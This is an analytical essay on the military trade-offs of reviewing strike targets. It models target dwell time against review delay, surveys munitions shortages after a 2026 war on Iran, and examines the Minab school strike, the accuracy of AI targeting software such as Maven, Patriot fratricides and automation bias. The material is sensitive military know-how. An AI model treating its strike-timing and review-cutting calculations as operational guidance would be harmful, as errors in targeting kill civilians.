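Real targets are probably less random than this. If every launcher stayed for exactly 30 minutes after detection and the force needed 20 of those minutes for the other steps, a nine-minute review would lose no launchers and an 11-minute review would lose them all. A drone that keeps a moving launcher in view can also extend the time available for a strike from minutes to hours.

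In Gaver and colleagues' model, "service" covers locating the target precisely, making sure that friendly forces and neutrals are out of range, and the weapon's flight. Longer service makes success more likely if the target is still there, but more targets leave in the meantime, so there is a best service time. In one set of calculations, halving the average time targets stayed shortened the best service time by only about a sixth, and success fell from 85% to 74%. Making targets arrive ten times as often, without shortening their stay, lowered success by the same amount because more of them left while waiting for service.

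The best service time changes so little because rushed attempts usually fail, so taking longer is worth losing some targets. But the model counts only successes. In it, a strike on the wrong target does no harm beyond the wasted effort, so the model cannot be used to decide how much checking is worthwhile.

### When the review is worth the losses

A fuller comparison sets the mistakes that a review prevents against the valid targets that it loses. A review pays when:

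(1 − p)dC > pV[1 − s(1 − r)]

- p is the share of nominations that are valid, meaning that a fully informed approver would strike them.
- d is the share of invalid nominations that the reviewers catch.
- C is the cost of striking an invalid target.
- V is the value of striking a valid one.
- s is the chance that a valid target is still there after the review.
- r is the share of valid targets that the reviewers wrongly refuse.

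The left side is the average harm the review prevents per nomination, and the right side is the average value it loses. The force strikes a valid target only if the target stays and the reviewers accept it, which happens with probability s(1 − r).

This example assumes that 90% of nominations are valid and that reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of the valid ones. The table gives the break-even ratio for a five-minute review, which is how many times greater the harm of a wrong strike must be than the value of a valid strike for the review to be worthwhile.

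| Share of errors caught | Mean dwell time 24 hours | Mean dwell time 30 minutes | Mean dwell time 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 8.8 | 29 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.3 |

A review that catches half the errors is justified for a fuel store that will be there tomorrow, even if a wrong strike does no more harm than a valid strike does good. For a launcher that typically leaves after five minutes, the same review is justified only if a wrong strike does at least 12 times as much harm as a valid strike does good. The quality of the review matters about as much as how long the target stays in place. A review that catches 80% of errors is slightly easier to justify for a launcher that typically leaves after half an hour than a review that catches 20% is for the fuel store.

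Accurate software weakens the case for review. For the half-hour launcher with half the errors caught, the ratio would rise from 3.5 to 39 if 99% of nominations were valid, and fall to 0.9 if only 70% were. Real values of p and d are hard to find, and a force that hasn't measured them cannot know which situation it is in.

The formula makes review look somewhat worse than it is. It treats a launcher that leaves as lost for good, although the force may find it again the next day. It also assumes that invalid targets stay put, but some civilian lorries would drive away during the review and escape a mistaken strike. The largest difficulty is that C and V must be in the same units. No calculation can settle how many launchers are worth a family's lives, and the law prohibits some strikes regardless of the totals.

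A force can also shorten the review instead of dropping it. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the last, which seems right for most checks. Suppose a review could eventually catch 80% of errors, catches 63% of those in the first two minutes, and a wrong strike does ten times as much harm as a valid one does good. With the other numbers unchanged, the best review lasts about 13 minutes for targets with a mean dwell time of a day, just under six minutes if the mean is half an hour, and just under three if it is five minutes. Cutting the dwell time from half an hour to five minutes therefore only halves the best length of review.

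### Afghanistan, 2001

The best-known complaints about slow approval come from the first weeks of the American war in Afghanistan. In 2005 the American research institute RAND published Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air campaign, written for the air command that had fought it. The history repeats a press report that the air operations centre had senior Taliban and al-Qaeda leaders in its sights as many as ten times in six weeks but never got clearance in time to attack.

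On the first night of the war, an armed Predator drone followed a convoy from a Taliban compound to a building in Kandahar. One analyst thought the building was a mosque, while another thought it was a house. Some of those watching thought they saw Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, get out. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war from Florida, was reportedly inclined to fire, but his lawyer warned that the convoy might be a ruse to make the Americans kill civilians. The rules also required a call to Washington. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, approved the strike immediately and telephoned the president, but by then the man had gone.

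A few weeks later, the Afghan commander Abdul Rashid Dostum learned that a Taliban commander was using one of his former houses as a headquarters. A Predator located it, and an aircraft could have destroyed it within minutes. Franks's intelligence director wanted Dostum to confirm the house from photographs, which took three days to reach him. It was the right house, but the Taliban had left. The check had a purpose, because Dostum had tried several times to get the Americans to bomb his rivals. Even so, RAND judges three days excessive, which seems right because the check only required Dostum to look at photographs.

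These cases fit the dwell-time model, but most of the delay was spent waiting for higher command. Erwin reports in *Air warfare tactics refined in Afghanistan* that crews were often in position to strike within ten minutes of identifying a target and then had to wait for a decision. Franks's headquarters had carried over its approval procedure from the patrols of Iraq's no-fly zones, where less was at stake. Florida and Washington were eight hours behind the operations centre in Saudi Arabia, so someone often had to be woken up to decide. Lawyers were still asking whether Omar counted as a "foreign leader", whom the United States might not be allowed to assassinate, and they had not yet vetted the Predator's missile. They could have dealt with both issues in the three weeks before the bombing started.

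Strikes could be much faster when someone nearby had the authority to approve them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* describes a 19-minute strike in Afghanistan in which a controller on the ground identified the target and a B-52 bombed it. The controller was allowed to approve certain kinds of target in that area, such as tanks. In Kosovo in 1999, when more than a dozen governments had a say, approving a fixed target took 14 days on average.

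The Bush administration had good reason to consider mistaken strikes very damaging. Heavy civilian casualties could have led Pakistan to close its airspace, which might have ended the campaign, and the president wanted to avoid any impression of a war against Islam. RAND accepts the strict rules but objects to the slow process for applying them.

Some of the lost targets may not have been valid. It is not certain, for example, that the man in Kandahar was Omar. Near Mazar-i-Sharif, the Americans detected a convoy that they estimated at 1,500 enemy fighters. A closer look revealed about 500 people, and nobody could tell whether they were all fighters. The group dispersed before anyone attacked. That convoy should not count as a loss caused by review, because the review showed how poor the first report was.

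RAND concludes that the delays "undeniably" prolonged the campaign. In *Air heads* (2006), an Armed Forces Journal review of that book and two other studies, the military analyst William Arkin agrees that headquarters micromanaged the war. But he finds it hard to imagine how the airmen's preferred approach could have worked any better in the first two months, when the Taliban abandoned Kabul. Smith writes that the compressed timelines of dynamic targeting contributed to higher civilian casualties than expected early in the war. There is fairly good evidence that slow approval lost some chances to kill leaders, but much weaker evidence that those chances would have shortened the war.

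### Approvals in series

American officers made similar complaints about the war against Islamic State. Beckett (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting*, interviewed five officers who had seen the targeting process first-hand. One had been unable to get weapon choices approved for weeks. Another said that each target passed through at least seven organisations, and a third said that several of them repeated the same intelligence review and collateral damage estimate. The staff eventually invented a shortcut that produced strikes in as little as three hours.

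Five interviews are a small sample, and the officers described problems other than approval. All but one said intelligence work limited the process, and those who worked on Syria said they had too few drones and other sensors.

A rough calculation shows how review by seven organisations could delay a strike by almost two days. If each organisation needs ten minutes to review a target, the reviews take 70 minutes in total. If the target also waits six hours for each review, the total rises to about 43 hours. The later reviews add little protection. Even if every reviewer independently caught half of the remaining errors, the first three would catch 88% of all errors and the other four would add less than 12 percentage points. Those four would add even less if all seven reviewers read the same file.

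The number of people who could approve targets was also a limit. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, there were too few to cover the whole day until the American commander delegated targeting authority to colonels in the headquarters at Baghdad and Erbil.

### Mobile launchers and artillery

Mobile launchers seem the obvious case in which a review step loses targets. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* (Secretary of Defense Rock, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter, cites a *Washington Post* report that the CIA believed Iran had kept about 75% of its mobile launchers through weeks of American and Israeli bombing. President Trump had told reporters that only 18% or 19% of Iran's missile capability was left.

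Neither figure shows that launchers survived because strikes needed approval. Iran stored missiles underground, and a review cannot delay a strike on a launcher that nobody has found. The newsletter compares the campaign with the hunt for Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991. In that war, the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, told Washington about time-sensitive strikes only after they happened, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If launchers were hard to destroy even then, approval in Washington was not the main obstacle.

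In an invented example, 100 launchers come out to fire, sensors find 20 of them, and each stays in place for half an hour on average. A five-minute review gives three of the 20 time to leave. Abolishing the review would therefore add three strikes, while doubling the number of launchers found would add 17 even with the review in place.

Some rocket launchers fire and hide too quickly for a second person to review the target. *Modeling Cognitive and Tactical Aspects in Hunter-Killer Missions* (Berman, 2006), written by an Israeli air force major, models an armed drone hunting such launchers. The operator has one minute to classify a possible launcher in the basic scenario and 27 seconds in a variant. That leaves time only for the operator's own check of the screen, which the model assumes may be less accurate under stress.

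Unlike the launcher, an enemy gun keeps firing during the review. At two rounds a minute, a five-minute review allows ten more shells to land, so the strike loses value even if the gun never moves. The evidence is also unusually good, because radar can trace shells back to their source. That makes p high, so a long check of the target's identity would find few errors. The staff still need to know whether civilians are near the gun, but they can learn much of this beforehand from up-to-date maps and no-strike lists.

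Lowrance and colleagues expect a large war to produce more fleeting targets, because many of an advanced army's vehicles will move in the 24 to 96 hours between planning and strike. The officers who handle dynamic targeting will have to consider more of these targets, with less time for each.

### Missile defence

Missile defence is the extreme case. Beckett lists the Phalanx gun, its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper and Israel's Iron Dome among the systems that can select and attack targets themselves. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres to a ship in five seconds, so if a reviewer needs ten seconds, every missile gets through. Because the deadline is fixed, s is 1 if the review finishes in time and 0 if it doesn't.

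The crew must therefore either let the gun fire without reviewing each target or not fire at all. Automatic fire has an average value of pV − (1 − p)C, compared with zero for not firing, so it makes sense only if pV is greater than (1 − p)C. If hitting the wrong object does as much harm (C) as stopping a missile does good (V), more than half of the objects the gun fires at must be missiles. If it does ten times as much harm, that share (p) must be above about 91%.

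At sea in wartime, a fast, low object heading straight for a ship is very likely to be a missile, and V includes the lives of the crew. An incoming object is less likely to be hostile where friendly aircraft are returning, as they were when the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado. As with class approval, people use their judgement beforehand, when they decide whether to switch the system on, which directions it covers, and what speed and course count as a threat.

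## How weapons supply limits the value of more targets

Approving a target sooner, or skipping approval altogether, adds a strike only if the force has a weapon to use on it.

### The smallest of four capacities

Over a long campaign, the number of targets a force can strike each day cannot exceed the smallest of four numbers:

- the targets its staff can develop
- the nominations its authorised officers can approve
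- the weapons it can launch, which depends on munitions and on the aircraft, ships and batteries that fire them
- the strikes its analysts can assess afterwards

Damage assessment is a looser limit than the others because a force can keep bombing without knowing the results, though it risks needless repeat attacks like those NATO made over Kosovo. Tollast and colleagues add that assessment tests the whole plan. Poor results are evidence against the original analysis of what the enemy depends on, and good results may make further strikes unnecessary.

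In this invented case, a headquarters doubles the number of nominations it can approve:

| Daily capacity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Targets developed | 400 | 400 |
| Nominations approved | 300 | 600 |
| Weapons launched, one per target | 200 | 200 |
| Strikes assessed | 250 | 250 |
| **Most strikes possible** | **200** | **200** |

The change adds no strikes, and the headquarters might do better to review each nomination more slowly. If its approvers spend 12 minutes on each of 300 nominations, they could spend 18 minutes on each of 200 and still find a target for every weapon. A few targets would leave during the extra six minutes, but the staff develops 400 a day and can replace them.

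Strikes also use up the missile stock, whereas approvers can review more targets the next day. If faster approval raised the rate from 200 to 300 strikes a day, at one missile per target, a stock of 6,000 would last 20 days instead of 30. Finishing ten days sooner could matter a lot, but the force would still strike only 6,000 targets.

Weapons supply varies by type, so a single figure can't describe it. A force with thousands of bombs may have very few missiles that can reach a headquarters behind strong air defences.

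### What the war on Iran used up

American missile stocks are secret, but CSIS has estimated them. Altman (2026), in *Severity Of America’s Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed In New Report*, gives the institute's figures for the 39-day campaign that began on February 28:

| Missile | Purpose | Stock before the war | Fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | Long-range strike from ships and submarines | about 3,100 | more than 1,000 |
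| JASSM | Long-range strike from aircraft | more than 4,000 | more than 1,100 |
| PrSM | Long-range strike from ground launchers | fewer than 100 | 40–70 |
| Patriot | Defence against aircraft and missiles | about 2,500 | 1,060–1,430 |
| THAAD | Defence against ballistic missiles | about 400 | 190–290 |

Smaller exchanges continued after the ceasefire, and by November American forces had used about two-thirds of their prewar stock of Patriot missiles, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026), which summarises Park's CSIS update, *Munition Inventories* (2026).

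The Pentagon is receiving only about 15 replacement Tomahawks and 20 Patriots a month, according to a CNN story in Egypt Independent. At that rate, replacing 1,000 Tomahawks would take five and a half years. Bigger orders should shorten the wait, but Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore* reports that CSIS thinks the wait could last until 2030 or 2031.

The Pentagon's inspector general confirmed a munitions shortfall in September, although a Pentagon spokesman told Altman that the military "has everything it needs". Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026) reports that munitions made up $22.3 billion of the Iran war's estimated $33.4 billion cost up to the end of June.

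In July, a lack of interceptors reportedly persuaded President Trump to call off a major attack on Iran, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). A CNN story carried by the television station KQ2, apparently about the same decision, says that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised the dwindling stockpile with Trump. Caine and others also described other drawbacks of escalating, so the shortage was probably not the only reason. Faster target approval would not have helped, because the missiles in short supply were needed to defend against Iran's response.

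It is harder to argue that weapons supply limited the number of strikes in the spring. US Central Command counted more than 12,000 targets hit, according to Army Times. Even if every Tomahawk and JASSM had hit a different target, they would account for less than a fifth of that total. American forces must have hit most of the rest with other weapons, probably in large part shorter-range bombs, which they have in large numbers. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* concludes that enough missiles remain for any plausible scenario against Iran, and that the risk lies in a future war, particularly with China.

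Losses also reduce the supply of launch platforms. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the United States has lost roughly a quarter of its MQ-9 Reaper drones. A Reaper can watch a target, strike it and film the damage, so each loss reduces three of the four capacities.

### Shells and interceptors in Ukraine

Ukraine has had shortages of both shells and missiles. Earlier in the war, its army was firing as many 155-millimetre shells in five days as the United States made in a month, according to an article linked from The Knowledge's *The Talks That Could Have Ended the War in Ukraine*. At that rate, American factories alone could have supplied only about a sixth of what Ukraine fired. A battery on a strict ration of shells gains little from a longer list of approved targets, but choosing better targets from that list helps it a good deal.

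The most serious missile shortage is of Patriots. CSIS reports that Ukraine has received about 600 since the war began and has few left, and that President Zelensky is seeking 300 more by this winter. The Pentagon itself receives that many in 15 months at the current rate.

A shortage of interceptors can also make speed more valuable. Suppose defenders fire two Patriot interceptors at each incoming missile. Destroying a launcher that would have fired five more missiles then saves ten interceptors, or half a month of American deliveries. That is a good reason to approve a strike on the launcher quickly, but only if the force has a weapon that can reach it. Ukraine has also been short of long-range missiles. The Biden administration reportedly sent "several hundred" ATACMS, an American missile with a range of about 180 miles, while Ukrainian reports put the number at 50.

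### How long missiles would last over Taiwan

The best-known estimate, from CSIS war games, is that the United States would run out of some long-range precision munitions in less than a week. Jones (2023) used the games in *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* to argue that American industry was unready for a large war. Fox News' *US could run out of key missiles ‘in about a week’* quoted Jones giving much the same figure in early 2026, so it is not an independent estimate. The Heritage Foundation's *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* describes a worse shortage in missile defence. It calculates that the United States has less than a tenth of the interceptors it would need for a long war with China, and would run out within days if China fired even a fraction of its missiles at American bases.

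JINSA (2026), a Washington institute that promotes military cooperation with Israel, compared the stocks left after the Iran campaign with those it thinks the United States needs:

| Missile | Remaining | Estimated need | Share of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 (a type of Patriot) | 1,100 | 4,200 | 26% |
| THAAD | 184 | 700 | 26% |
| Tomahawk | 2,250 | 2,975 | 76% |
| JASSM-ER (the longer-range JASSM) | 1,500 | 3,850 | 39% |

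These figures are rough. The Council on Foreign Relations counts fewer than 830 Patriots of all types and about 2,000 Tomahawks. JINSA estimates the need at 3.5 or more times what the United States fired at Iran in 39 days, which is a planning rule rather than a forecast.

American forces fired an average of about 26 Tomahawks a day at Iran. At that pace, 2,250 would last nearly three months, and running out in a week would take much heavier firing. The war had little effect on stocks of long-range anti-ship missiles, which would be critical against an invasion fleet, but CSIS expects those stocks to dwindle rapidly in a war with a strong naval power.

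The war has also affected Taiwan's own supplies. According to Altman, the acting navy secretary told the Senate in May that the United States had paused arms sales to Taiwan to keep enough munitions for the Iran war.

### Why scarce weapons reward deliberation

Tollast and colleagues argue that a force that can find and strike targets quickly but has few munitions will probably still need the planning and liaison between headquarters that modern targeting technology is supposed to reduce or eliminate. For example, a brigade might use its weapons on enemy drone crews one by one, while a corps could bomb the rail yards and bridges the crews need to come within range. They also warn that allies with poorly connected systems could fire several scarce missiles at the same target.

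A limited supply of weapons is a reason to take time choosing between targets. It also strengthens the case for checking whether each target is genuine, because a missile that hits the wrong building is no longer available for the right one.

Suppose a force has 300 nominations, 270 of them valid, but only 100 missiles. If it fires at nominations chosen at random, about 90 missiles will hit valid targets. If it adds a review that catches half of the 30 errors, wrongly refuses 5% of the valid targets and gives 15% of the rest time to leave, about 218 valid targets and 15 invalid ones will remain. About 94 of the 100 missiles will then hit valid targets. The force gets a better result despite losing more than 50 valid targets, even before counting any benefit to civilians.

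With 300 missiles, the same review would reduce the number of valid targets struck from 270 to 218. The result is different because a force short of missiles can use the weapon it saved on the next target in line. When it loses a target, it gives up only the difference in value between that target and its replacement. That difference is small for one supply lorry among hundreds, but could be enormous for a launcher about to fire at a city.

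### When weapons are not the limit

In the opening hours of a war, weapons stocks are full and many enemy units have not yet dispersed. Tollast and colleagues cite reports that the United States carried out nearly 900 strikes on Iran in the first 12 hours. A force that chooses when to attack can approve most of its first targets beforehand. A force under attack has less time to prepare, and many of its best targets, such as ships carrying an invasion force, will be moving. For those first hours or days, approval could be the smallest of the four capacities.

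Ordinary weapons are plentiful. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the war on Iran has not depleted American stocks of mortars, artillery shells and gravity bombs. According to CSIS, a bomb with a JDAM guidance kit is as precise as a Tomahawk, but an aircraft has to fly over enemy territory to drop it, so bombs are a poor substitute for missiles while enemy air defences still work. *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026) warns that American forces may have to fall back on munitions with ranges under 300 miles. Once a force controls the air, however, it may have far more bombs than approved targets.

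Cheap drones could change the balance further. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* recommends that American industry concentrate on "precise mass", or large numbers of inexpensive, accurate weapons. If a force could launch 2,000 drones a day but approve only 500 targets, approval would limit its strikes if most of the drones got through. But if jamming and air defences stopped three out of every four, 500 targets would be enough to use them all. Cheap weapons also weaken the purely military case for checking targets, since a wasted drone matters much less than a wasted Tomahawk, but a lower price does not reduce the harm a mistaken strike does to civilians.

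Some forces are shorter of targets than of weapons. Hart says NATO does not have the targeting capacity to deal with hundreds of targets a day. If a force can develop fewer targets than it can approve or strike, faster development will add strikes, but faster approval alone will not.

### Targets struck and war aims achieved

A force can strike more targets without getting closer to its war aims. In late May, weeks after the main campaign against Iran, American forces were still shooting down Iranian drones, and Kuwait intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile. In July, Trump was weighing another major attack, and in November he was still considering whether to resume the war, according to Park. By then, the United States had struck more than 12,000 targets.

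Tollast and colleagues acknowledge that the campaigns in Gaza and Iran both killed many thousands of combatants and crippled military infrastructure, but they do not yet count either as a strategic victory. They warn against misplaced faith in speed and scale. In their view, officials come to see near-perfect surveillance and near-instant strikes as the solution, when targeting decisions should follow from a clear strategy with achievable goals.

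The assessment does not define strategic victory in either war, and the word "yet" leaves room for a different verdict later. Supporters of the strikes could reply that Iran and Hamas would have been more dangerous without them, which nobody can test. Still, the assessment is a good reason to doubt that more strikes alone would have changed the result. Commanders generally try to hit the most important targets first, so an extra thousand fixed targets in Iran would probably have been less important than those already struck. The main exceptions are targets that commanders could not have struck earlier, such as a leader who has just come out of hiding or a launcher that has just left its tunnel.

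## What wrong targets cost and whether reviewers catch them

If half of a list of 1,000 nominations are wrong, the force gains no more than it would from a list of 500 correct ones, and it carries out 500 extra strikes. Striking the wrong targets can also do further harm. Accuracy is therefore part of the military value of AI target generation, and the case for approval safeguards depends on how many errors reviewers catch.

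### What the attacker loses

An attacker always loses the weapon it fires at a wrong target. At the current rate of about 15 Tomahawks a month, two fired at the wrong building use up four days' deliveries. An aircrew that bombs a dummy launcher takes the same risk from air defences as one that bombs a real launcher. The real launcher survives, and if the dummy also fools the damage analysts, they may stop looking for the real one.

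Strikes on wrong targets sometimes kill people on the attacker's own side. An American strike in Somalia on September 28, 2016, killed up to 22 friendly forces, according to *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026).

Civilian deaths can also strengthen the enemy. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter, Iyengar and colleagues, 2010) compared Afghan districts with similar histories of violence and found that a typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians led to about six more insurgent attacks in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. It did not find the same lasting effect in Iraq, so the size of this effect varies from war to war.

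Governments also react to wrong strikes. In 2024 the Iraqi government condemned American strikes it said had hit its security forces and civilian sites. Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify the targets, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identifies as a 20-year-old student. The diplomatic damage was much greater in May 1999, when American bombs meant for a Yugoslav arms agency hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. China suspended military talks with the United States, which later paid $28 million for the damage to the building.

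Most wrong strikes probably cost far less than that, but rare disasters can account for most of the average. If 99 wrong strikes in 100 each cost one unit and the last costs 1,000, the average is about 11. A commander who estimated the average from a week without a disaster would put it much too low.

### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, 168 of them children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), United Nations investigators attribute at least 178 civilian deaths to two strikes, the one on the school and another on a sports centre in a different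 city. Their count for the school must therefore be lower than Iran's.

The evidence that the missile was American is strong. The legal analysis site Just Security cites video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door on the same day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to that base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 show people playing in the yard, according to Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), which relays a CNN report.

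The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military had used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, three years after the fence appeared, so their age alone does not explain the mistake. Catching it also required someone to notice the fence and ask what was behind it.

The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that one analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB, the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

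Even so, both databases indicated that information on Iranian targets needed updating, and alerts appeared in the platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two of them cited "expediency" as the reason. Pentagon leaders were also pressing junior officers to supply targets quickly, according to Xinhua. Analysts first updated the entries for the most threatening targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and many lower-priority entries were still out of date when the war began.

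Updating the launchers first made sense, but striking the sites that nobody had updated is much harder to justify. Buildings don't move, so by the dwell-time calculation, delaying the strike to check them again would have done little harm. Surprise may still have some value against fixed sites, because people and equipment leave a base once bombing starts. But recent images of Minab already existed. If there were also recent images of the other sites, 21 analysts spending ten minutes on each site could have checked 1,000 sites in one eight-hour shift.

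It is unclear whether Central Command asked for vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. But vetting would have caught the error only if the vetters had checked information outside the target folder. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

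AI's part in the school strike is uncertain. The Decoder says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Semafor's sources blame people for the strike, and no public evidence shows that a model nominated the building. The site had been in the database for years, so software didn't need to discover it. Software may still have contributed indirectly, by passing on an old entry as if it were current or by leading commanders to expect more targets than analysts could check, but both possibilities are guesses for now.

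Better software might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. According to Semafor, a fair amount of public information showed a school on the site. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

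The Pentagon has not published its findings. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command was still holding it in July. Cohen's sources said the command had also restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders still striking Iran avoid similar mistakes. Nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, a full review of the imagery and other intelligence. An official replied that the investigation replaced that review and needed more time because the failures went back years. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said the department would hold the report until after the midterm elections. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026)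 says the findings were still unreleased on November 26.

The account of the ignored warnings therefore rests on anonymous officials. It fits the satellite images and the Los Angeles Times findings, but who dismissed which warning is still unknown. Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that the UN investigators concluded American forces had aimed at the school building itself, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. The investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that this was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. Their conclusion about the aim is compatible with the reports of old data, because planners can hit the building they chose and still be wrong about what it is.

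### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is a single case, which says little about whether AI makes errors more common. Airwars attempted a broader comparison in November 2026. It has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, and Katrina Manson's book dates Maven's arrival at an air base there to December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results, from which the deaths per strike follow:

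| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for about 19. The change in the rate is also uncertain. One in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is only about nine, so a rise from one in seven to one in five could easily be chance.

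The rules for approving strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those requirements and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Either Maven or the looser rules could therefore explain the rise in deaths.

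Shabibi's main conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that, but they are weak evidence that Maven increased harm. A better study would compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules, but outsiders cannot do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which people seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct detection. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly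 identified a vehicle but people wrongly treated it as hostile, a mistake that a reviewer who checked only the label would not have caught.

### How often the software is wrong

The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy are old. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Manson's book reports that the first generation of models detected fewer than 30% of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain and at times fewer than 10%.

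Maven has changed a great deal since these figures were collected, so they are better treated as evidence about an earlier version than about the system in 2026. There seems to be no comparable public test of the version that American forces used over Iran.

A single accuracy figure would not show what share of nominations are wrong, because that also depends on how rare real targets are. Suppose software examines 10,000 vehicles, 50 of which are launchers. If it finds 45 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles, it produces about 100 false alarms, so more than two-thirds of its nominations are wrong.

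If a reviewer correctly judges 84% of the real launchers and 84% of the false alarms, 38 launchers and 16 other vehicles remain on the list. The share of valid nominations rises from 31% to 70%, but the reviewer wrongly rejects seven launchers. This assumes that the reviewer and the software make unrelated mistakes. If both mistake a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher, for example, the review will catch fewer errors than calculated here.

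An enemy can create such cases on purpose. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Decoys cause the opposite error, in which something harmless is mistaken for a target. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported, citing Ukrainian officials, that Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles. The Russians reportedly used drones to find the copies, so a person reviewing the same video would probably have made the same mistake. Heat readings, radar or watching for an hour to see whether the vehicle moved would have been more useful than a second reviewer.

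### The Patriot crew and the missing second source

In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing its two crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident report says the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, longer than the ten seconds ARI gives. It also found that the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and that the battery lacked the communications to get a wider picture of the air traffic. The Patriot crew had trained to recognise general types of threat but not to spot false alarms.

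If the British figure is right, a minimum review time of five or even 30 seconds would not have saved the Tornado. The crew needed another source of information. According to the accident report, if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile.

Early that April, a Patriot accidentally killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the "ready" order. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement. In 2003 the coalition flew tens of thousands of sorties and Iraq fired few missiles, so a threat warning was much more likely to be false than in a war with heavy missile attacks and few friendly aircraft.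 Trusting the software would have been sensible in that kind of war.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a well-known experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task with several gauges to watch. Half had a computer aid that announced important events. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid might not be.

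On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, and students followed it about 65% of the time. They could see the correct evidence and faced no pressure from an enemy. But they were novices doing several tasks at once, so the results may not apply to trained officers.

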